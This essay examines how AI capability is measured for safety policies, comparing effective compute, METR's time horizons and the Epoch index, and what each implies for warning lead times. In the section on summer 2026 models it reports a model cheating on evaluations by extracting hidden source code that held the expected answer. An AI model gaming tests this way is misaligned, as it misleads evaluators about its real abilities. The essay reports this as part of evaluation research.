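Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a footnote with figures for what doubling the pace of progress would mean. If compute and efficiency each improve threefold a year, effective compute rises ninefold a year. At twice the pace, it rises 81-fold, because each year brings two years' progress. Doubling the pace would therefore shorten the time a sixfold buffer lasts from 9.8 months to 4.9.

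Some of the dangers these policies were meant to guard against would cause such a speed-up. One of the critical levels in Google DeepMind's first framework was the ability to greatly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. If efficiency had been improving threefold a year, it would then improve 27-fold a year. With compute still growing fivefold a year, a sixfold buffer would shrink from 7.9 months to 4.4. AI systems would probably speed up research somewhat before reaching this level, so the buffer would already be shrinking as they approached it.

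A company could instead choose the warning time it needs and calculate the buffer from the current growth rate of effective compute. Six months' warning requires a buffer of about 3.9-fold when effective compute grows 15-fold a year, but about 11.6-fold when it grows 135-fold, as in the example of tripled progress. The company would have to notice the faster growth early, because a larger buffer means a lower alarm level, which its latest model may already have passed.

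### What the companies use now

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps a buffer but links testing to releases. The company carries out a full assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It assesses a later version if the model has become materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. Google DeepMind may lower these thresholds or test more often if progress makes the buffer inadequate. In principle, this solves the problem of a shrinking buffer, but it lets the company decide what is adequate, whereas outsiders could convert the old sixfold rule into months and criticise the result.

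Anthropic has changed its policy more extensively. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. This version requires Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the overall risk from its models, given their capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, so it asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe.

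OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the final version of the draft. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that its tests had to keep up because models were improving more often, sometimes without major new training runs.

### Forecasts that use effective compute

Forecasters have also used effective compute to estimate how far away a dangerous level is. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grew a steady 15-fold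 a year, that would take 3.4 years. Davidson also modelled rising investment and AI speeding up research, and his median estimate was about three years. The 10,000-fold figure was a judgement based on loose evidence, such as how abilities vary with brain size among animals.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, bases its effective compute requirement on task length. One milestone in its timelines model is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The modellers choose the time horizon they think such a system would have, then extrapolate from how horizons have risen with effective compute to calculate how much is needed. They can add a further gap to this requirement. The date depends on how fast effective compute grows, so they can account for both a slowdown in spending and help from AI in research.

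The effective compute required depends heavily on the shape of the extrapolation. Suppose the chosen horizon is eight doublings away and the next doubling requires a fourfold rise in effective compute. If every doubling requires the same fourfold rise, the total requirement is about 65,000 times today's level, which is 4.1 years away if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If each doubling instead requires 10% less than the one before, measured on a logarithmic scale, the total falls to about 2,700 times today's level, which is 2.9 years away at the same growth rate.

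A commenter on the model objected to shortening forecasts in this way. The usual argument for easier doublings is that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. The commenter thought this describes how horizons relate to capability and gives no reason to expect capability sooner. One of the modellers replied that a very high time horizon is direct evidence that a system is an Automated Coder. That is a good answer if the modellers can identify the horizon an Automated Coder needs independently of the curve, because the date of a fixed milestone doesn't depend on the scale used to measure progress. But if they choose that horizon by extending the present trend, a different curve is a reason to reconsider the horizon too.

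Whitfill and colleagues used effective compute to estimate what a slowdown in spending would do. They start by assuming that the time horizon $Y$ depends only on effective compute. Its growth rate is then

$$\frac{d \ln Y}{dt} = \gamma \left( \frac{d \ln C}{dt} + \frac{d \ln A}{dt} \right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. They also assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments and that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits how many experiments a company can run. In the long run, efficiency then grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, which in this model means that $\gamma$ is constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the time horizon.

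Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because AI reaches the 80% milestone later, so more of the progress towards it takes place during the slowdown.

To check the assumption about $\gamma$, they plotted time horizons against training compute for two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after they adjusted for models trained on more or less text than was optimal for their size. They do not consider this decisive because there were only two families, they estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks, and gains levelled off somewhat among the largest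 models.

The assumption about experiments matters more for lead time. The last column of the table above is calculated with compute flat and efficiency still improving sixfold a year. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency gains would gradually die away if experimental compute stopped growing. Each fourfold step would take longer than the last, so the 9.3 months would be too short. Progress could instead continue or accelerate if AI systems could do so much of the research that compute was no longer the main constraint. The model explicitly excludes this possibility.

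### Is effective compute an independent measure of capability?

Developers infer effective compute from a model's performance, although the name suggests a measure of the resources used to train it. Anthropic's first policy defined it as roughly the compute needed to train a model without any improvements in technique, and proposed estimating it by tracking capabilities, for instance through the model's error on a set of test data. Google DeepMind called it "a measure of the performance of a foundation model". If effective compute is a measure of performance, the claim that capability rises with it is true by definition, and it cannot be independent evidence of how capable a model is.

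The equation that Ho and colleagues used shows that this objection is correct. Let $b_0$ be the quality of methods in the reference year. Efficiency is then $\ln A = (b - b_0)/k$, and adding $\ln C$ gives

$$\ln E = \frac{S - b_0}{k}$$

Training compute cancels out, so the logarithm of effective compute is the capability score in different units. If outsiders overestimate a model's training compute by a factor of four, they underestimate its efficiency by the same factor, and $E$ does not change. The error affects only the split between compute and efficiency, which matters for forecasting what would happen if compute growth slowed.

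Defenders of the metric can reply that it still makes testable predictions. A model's effective compute, estimated from one set of results, should predict its other results, whether the model reached that level through more operations or better methods. There is some evidence for this, as Ho and colleagues found that their score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. That is enough to make effective compute useful for scheduling tests, since companies use the tests, rather than the metric, to check for dangerous abilities.

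Effective compute still depends on which results a company uses to calculate it. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores. A company that calculated effective compute from pretraining loss would have found almost no increase between them, so a fourfold rule would not have required a new test. Anthropic's three-month rule would have covered this case.

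Effective compute also becomes more hypothetical the further models move from the reference year. If it grows 15-fold a year from GPT-4's estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, it reaches about $7 \times 10^{28}$ operations in 2023 terms after three years. Nobody has trained a model with that much compute using 2023 methods, so nobody knows what such a model could do. The number comes from extending a curve fitted to much smaller models.

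Different ways of extending the curve give very different estimates of effective compute for the same models. In the AI Futures Project's model, GPT-5 has 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which implies only about a 520-fold difference with their average $k$. OpenAI released the models 2.4 years apart, so effective compute grew about 46-fold a year by the first estimate and 13.5-fold by the second.

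The difference cancels out if a forecaster takes the gap and the growth rate from the same source. Another jump of the same size would then take 2.4 years either way. But combining the 10,000-fold gap with 13.5-fold annual growth gives 3.5 years, and combining the 520-fold gap with 46-fold annual growth gives 1.6 years.

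## Task length: METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon, usually the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured in hours of human work, a unit that people outside the field would recognise, unlike any used for effective compute. Many forecasts depend on the time horizon. The AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

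### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. The tasks range from short ones, such as looking up a fact, to ones that take a person more than a working day.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's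 estimate instead.

The AI gets the same instructions. METR connects it to software that lets it use tools and run commands, adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the AI six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and change the scores where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

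Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. A more able model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how fast the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, and at 80% it is $\ln 4$, so the two horizons are

$$h_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \qquad h_{80} = 2^{(\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta}$$

On the first version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56, so GPT-5 should complete about 64% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and about 36% of tasks twice as long.

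Actual results are more uneven than the curve. METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an AI runs. An AI typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, and a model that keeps working for a day may still fail at a task that takes a person two hours. A model also cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

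### How the doubling time has changed

In its 2025 paper, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This exponential trend fitted the data much better than the two alternatives METR tried, a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises without limit as it approaches a fixed date.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, although the pre-2023 models kept their old scores. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a little over four months. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% with the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The trend became steeper because the early models' horizons fell and the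 later ones' rose, though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The starting year has an even larger effect. On the new tasks, the doubling time is 131 days when METR counts from 2023 and 89 days when it counts from 2024. Whether AI progress in general sped up in 2024 is disputed. *METR Time Horizons*, a response to the new version, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

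Growth in the time horizon had not slowed by November 2026, when METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated test includes tasks estimated to take humans much longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

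### The latest models and their error bars

GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, according to Faisal. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so this figure is less reliable than the ones METR gave for models in 2025.

On Time Horizon 1.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. Two and a half months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6's interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. METR has since labelled all measurements above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 as unreliable.

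Testers had two further problems with the models of summer 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. If such runs count as successes, the horizon includes skill at breaking the test, which might itself be dangerous but is not the ability the tasks were designed to measure.

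In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and put her median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40, so a working week is near the top of her range. The comparison is imperfect because METR has since changed the tasks, but a forecaster who relied on the seven-month doubling time would have expected much less than a working week.

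### From two working days to a working month

Suppose a 16-hour horizon gives warning, and AI becomes dangerous when it can do a month of skilled work, which METR counts as 167 hours. The lead time is the number of doublings between the two levels multiplied by the doubling time $d$:

$$T = d \log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4\,d$$

The second column of results below uses a stricter danger level. The warning still comes when AI's 50% horizon reaches 16 hours, but AI counts as dangerous only when its 80% horizon reaches 167 hours.

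| Doubling time | Danger at 50% reliability | Danger at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019) | 24 months | 41 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 15 months | 25 months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10 months | 17 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 12 months | 21 months |

Models take longer to reach a given time horizon at 80% success than at 50%. GPT-5's 50% horizon, for example, was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio holds for later models, one with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of just under 3 hours, which would have to double 5.8 times to reach a working month.

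If the warning level also used 80% reliability, the lead time would return to 3.4 doublings, because METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates. Both levels would arrive about two and a half doublings later. A policy therefore has to state the reliability for each level, since mixing reliabilities adds 9 months to the estimated lead time at the latest growth rate and 17 months at the oldest.

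Some dangers may require much less than 50% reliability. An attacker who can try again after each failure might need only one success in ten. On GPT-5's curve, the 10% horizon is about 15 times the 50% horizon. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 10% horizon of nearly 240 hours, so by this standard it would already have passed the danger level when the warning came. Retrying doesn't always help, though. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, and it might have failed a hundred more.

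These calculations also extend the curve beyond the evidence. In a post for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors explains that the curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit results on short and long tasks separately. If a model improves on very long tasks, the whole curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can fall, even if it has become no worse at short tasks. The formula would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but the author says estimating such a figure would require roughly 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in almost none of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

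By November 2026, the best models had time horizons past 16 hours. Starting from 40 hours, a horizon of one working month is 2.1 doublings away, which takes about 7 months at the latest doubling rate and 14 at the oldest. Models would then reach it between mid-2027 and early 2028, compared with 2030 in METR's original extrapolation.

### Errors in the human times

An error in a model's horizon moves the starting point of the forecast. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 5.0 to 1.3 doublings short of a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, the lead time estimated from that model alone could be anywhere from 5 to 18 months.

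METR calculates its intervals as if the human time for each task were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertain human times. The intervals on the horizons became 14% wider, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler also calculated that if METR's workers were systematically faster or slower than they should be, by as much as individual workers differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. This would not affect a forecaster who places both levels on METR's own scale. For one who defines danger as a month of work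 for an ordinary professional, it would shift the estimate by 1.2 doublings, or about 4 months at the latest rate.

Errors that grow with task length would change the slope of the time-horizon trend. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had timings from people, and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that a consistent mistake in the other estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose experts estimate the length of short tasks correctly but overestimate week-long ones by a factor of two. A measured rise from 5 hours to 40 in a year (three doublings) would really be a rise from 5 to 20 (two doublings). The doubling time would be six months instead of four, close to the rate that METR found in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related bias, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers, and asked METR for the data to test it.

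### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$ that all the AI systems share:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $j$ labels the AI system, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. A fuller version of the model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and lets related tasks be unusually hard or easy together.

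As the opening section described, $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the improvement from 4 minutes to 15 may therefore have been quite small.

This affects how much of the past trend a forecaster should extend. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour. That is a doubling every 2.7 months, and most of that growth was on the flat stretch, where each doubling required less added capability. The flat stretch may therefore explain part of the fast growth since 2024, and a forecast that extends the 89-day rate to month-long tasks would be too early.

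It does not explain the growth over the next nine months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, both beyond the flat stretch. The horizon rose from about 1 hour to more than 5, doubling about every 3.6 months. The individual horizons are uncertain, so the exact rates are too. But if the horizon kept doubling almost as fast once the doublings became harder, then ability as Nguyen and Fithian measure it grew faster than before, while METR's chart stayed close to a straight line.

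Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But their reanalysis relies on a curve fitted to shorter tasks, so it can't show whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, for tasks that take between a week and a month.

### Lewis's objection

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) treats the time horizon as roughly the exponential of a test score, so the horizon's dramatic growth comes largely from the choice of unit.

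The formula for $h_{50}$ shows what he means, because $\alpha$ is in the exponent. Imagine a test whose tasks are evenly spread over the logarithm of human time, from $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$, and a model that completes every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. If it completes a share $s$ of the tasks, its horizon is

$$h = t_{\min}\left(\frac{t_{\max}}{t_{\min}}\right)^{s}$$

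The longest tasks in METR's original test were about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. With that range, each 10-percentage-point gain on the test multiplies the time horizon by 2.5. A linear rise in the score, such as from 50% to 60% to 70%, therefore becomes exponential growth when converted into hours.

The time horizon rose by nearly 7 hours in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, more than the little over 5 hours it had gained between GPT-2 in 2019 and Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything before it. Counted in doublings, the rise was 1.2, compared with 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Lewis's point is that the data do not favour either hours or doublings as a measure of capability, even though doublings sound more sensible. People choose the logarithmic axis because it gives a tidy line.

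The two readings also give different lead times. The horizon would take almost five years to go from 16 hours to 167 if it kept rising by 7 hours every two and a half months, but only about seven months if it kept multiplying at the pace of that one step. By November 2026, the first method would have predicted a horizon of about 36 hours and the second about 220. The actual result was roughly 40 hours, much closer to the first prediction, though a straight line had fitted the longer history badly. Both forecasts rely on a single step between two models, each with a wide error bar, which is a poor basis for extrapolation.

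### Human time as a currency

Defenders of the horizon can reply that time is a natural unit for measuring work. An employer pays ten times as much for ten hours as for one, so hours form a ratio scale of the labour that an AI could replace, whether or not they also measure its intelligence. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that human time provides a way to compare scores across different tests. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph, so no ordinary test is both easy enough to measure it and hard enough to challenge a 2026 model. Nguyen and Fithian regard this link to an outside scale as the key idea of METR's chart, and they consider the Epoch index harder to interpret because it lacks such a link.

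This reply works for someone who wants to know how large a piece of work an AI can take on, but it is weaker as evidence about difficulty. If hours were a good measure of difficulty, models should do worse on higher-priced jobs, since price should reflect the hours an engineer would need. OpenAI found no such correlation on SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance software jobs. The METR post lists this among the time horizon's limitations and says the reason is still unclear.

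The amount of labour replaced does not follow directly from the horizon either. According to the same author, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To estimate how much AI speeds up research, METR would also need to know how much time people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the results.

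The currency argument helps most in estimating lead time when the danger itself consists of work. If the worry is that AI could carry out a project that takes an expert a month (167 working hours), the threshold follows from the description of the danger, so nobody has to guess it by extending the chart. Lewis's objection is then much weaker, as it is for any fixed milestone.

### What a month-long horizon would mean

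The METR author's remaining reservations are mostly about how well the tasks match real work. The tasks are well defined and need little background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project well. AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge its work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Automatically checked tasks also resemble the exercises developers use in reinforcement learning, so it is hard to build such a test without overstating the models' ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives far shorter horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google than METR's data would suggest.

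Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, models' horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but their horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. At those ratios, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes in on-screen work, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If a dangerous project needed both skills and the gap stayed the same, the weaker skill would delay the danger by 19 to 24 months at the latest doubling rate.

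The meaning of the danger level becomes less clear as the tasks get longer. METR's original tasks are all self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. The author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. The tests include no conversation with a person during a task, so their results can't show which is right. Two reasonable ways of extending the set of tasks could therefore give quite different trends.

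The shape of the trend at these lengths is just as uncertain. According to the METR author, changing how fast doublings get easier in the AI Futures Project's model can move its forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to determine the right rate.

METR itself has had to judge danger without a time-horizon estimate. In June it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although the tasks that might have measured this had become too easy for the model. The testers relied partly on watching it work on an open-ended research problem, where it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

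## Benchmark indices: the Epoch index and Anthropic's acceleration threshold

METR uses the time tasks take humans as a common scale because no ordinary test is suitable for measuring both GPT-2 and a 2026 model. Benchmark indices get around this problem by linking many tests of different difficulty. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes using a method that Ho and colleagues developed.

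### From benchmark scores to one number

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The slope $\alpha_b$ is high when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, so that a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. The link function, which converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score, is assumed to be the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

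Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives $\sigma(3 \times -0.43)$, or 22%, for GPT-4o and $\sigma(3 \times 0.45)$, or 79%, for GPT-5.

In practice, Epoch AI starts with the scores and uses a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. This is a form of item response theory, a statistical method from human exams that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tests together. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so the fit can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. These links are fairly sparse, because Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

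The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if a constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all multiplied by a positive constant and the slopes are divided by the same constant. Epoch AI fixes both the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper is about 24 points on the published index. This choice of scale cannot affect a lead time.

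Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set the record of 174 on the Epoch index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter two days later. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied it. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5's score of 150 is 24 points below Fable 5.2's and about 24 points above GPT-4's, which Epoch AI had earlier put at about 126. It took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 15 months to get from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. If AI became dangerous at 24 points above Fable 5.2's score, that level would be 21 months away at 14 points a year, or 15 months away at the pace since GPT-5. GPT-4's score is uncertain, though, with an interval from 115 to 133, so the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 could be anything from 17 to 35 points.

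A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A developer whose models are relatively strong at coding will gain on the index whenever Epoch AI adds another coding benchmark.

### Where the spacing comes from

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, one unit of capability takes a model's score from 50% to 73%, a second unit takes it to 88%, and a third to 95%. These gains count as equal only because the link function is logistic. The table gives their sizes under three link functions, with the gain from 50% to 73% set to 1 in each.

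| Gain in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because benchmark scores have generally risen in roughly that shape, both with compute and over time. That is a good reason to reject the straight line, but little reason to prefer the logistic curve to the normal one, which is also S-shaped.

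For the index as a whole, the choice between them matters less than it appears from the table, because a model that scores near the top of one benchmark usually scores in the middle of a harder one. Lewis accepts this and expects a different link function to change the gaps between neighbouring models but not the overall pattern. Even replacing every score with the model's rank gives a similar chart, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97.

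His more serious objection concerns the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. Suppose each benchmark may have its own rising curve $g_b$, so that a model's score is $g_b(C_m)$. Now relabel capability with any increasing function, $C' = f(C)$, and replace each curve with $g'_b(C') = g_b(f^{-1}(C'))$. Every predicted score is the same as before:

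$$g'_b(C'_m) = g_b\big(f^{-1}(f(C_m))\big) = g_b(C_m)$$

No set of benchmark results could then favour $C$ over $C'$, and the results would determine only the order of the models. Requiring all benchmarks to share one curve rules out most of these relabellings, because they would bend the curves of easy and hard benchmarks in different ways. The index is an interval scale if the benchmarks do share a curve, and otherwise it is ordinal. Lewis doubts that they do. If they did, a rise from 22% to 37% would have to represent the same gain in capability as one from 88% to 95% on every benchmark, whether it tests chemistry or debugging.

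### Epoch AI's case for measuring changes of pace

Epoch AI launched the index as a way to follow trends over longer periods and perhaps reveal changes in the pace of progress. Its staff argued that the index suits this better than time horizons do, because it draws on far more varied data and a model can raise its score only by doing well on benchmarks on which other models score poorly. They conceded that a score means little on its own. Nobody has worked out what score would correspond to human-level AI, let alone to a dangerous ability.

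There is some evidence that the spacing is useful. The fit contains no release dates or compute figures, yet Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved at a steady 0.55 units a year. Their score also predicts time horizons, as mentioned earlier. In minutes, the formula is

$$h \approx e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the published index, or about 3.45 in the paper's units, which gives a horizon of 57 hours. METR's tests in November 2026 found a horizon of about 40 hours. The formula was therefore off by half a doubling, which is a good result because it was fitted a year earlier to much weaker models, and especially because METR had since changed its tasks.

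A sudden change of pace is also harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. Suppose capability starts rising faster on a particular day. Capability is at the same level $x$ just before and just after the change, so relabelling the axis with a smooth function $f$ multiplies both speeds by the same factor, $f'(x)$, and leaves their ratio unchanged. If Epoch AI could measure speed over a few days, Lewis's objection to the spacing would not apply to a claimed acceleration.

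But only a few models a year set a new record, so Epoch AI has to compare average speeds over a year or more. During that time the models reach levels where each point may be worth more or less than before, and the factors no longer cancel.

### The disputed acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 that had set a record on the index. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, an acceleration of about 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, after a penalty for the extra complexity. Growth in METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40%, in October 2024.

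Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. The estimate may be too early because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a one-off jump, connected lines could fit it only by starting to climb beforehand. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI allowed for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. It found both a jump and a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted later results about as well, and a different spacing of the index's scale could straighten a smooth bend.

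*METR Time Horizons*, the response to METR's updated test described earlier, raises the concern that the faster growth in horizons might come from METR's choice of coding tasks. For reassurance, its author looked at the Epoch index, which also showed the rate of progress roughly doubling in early 2024.

Lewis thinks the two may share a fault. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. He calculates that their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so they separate models more sharply. A half-unit gain in capability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, and from 50% to 88% on one with a slope of 4.

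In principle, the fit corrects for this by estimating each benchmark's slope. But it also includes a penalty that pulls extreme estimates inwards, and Lewis finds that the newer benchmarks' slopes are about twice as steep without it. If the published slopes are too shallow, the fit places the newer models too far apart to match the wide spread of scores. The mix of skills tested has also changed. A capability score that increasingly reflects mathematics and coding will rise faster once developers train for those subjects, even if other abilities improve at the old pace.

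METR's test also combines two kinds of task. About a quarter are single steps in software work, which take a person seconds, and most of the others are longer projects. The trend steepens at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks and started to make progress on the long ones. A long project requires many steps to go right in a row, so a small improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. For instance, if a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%. Steady progress could therefore look like an acceleration on METR's chart as well.

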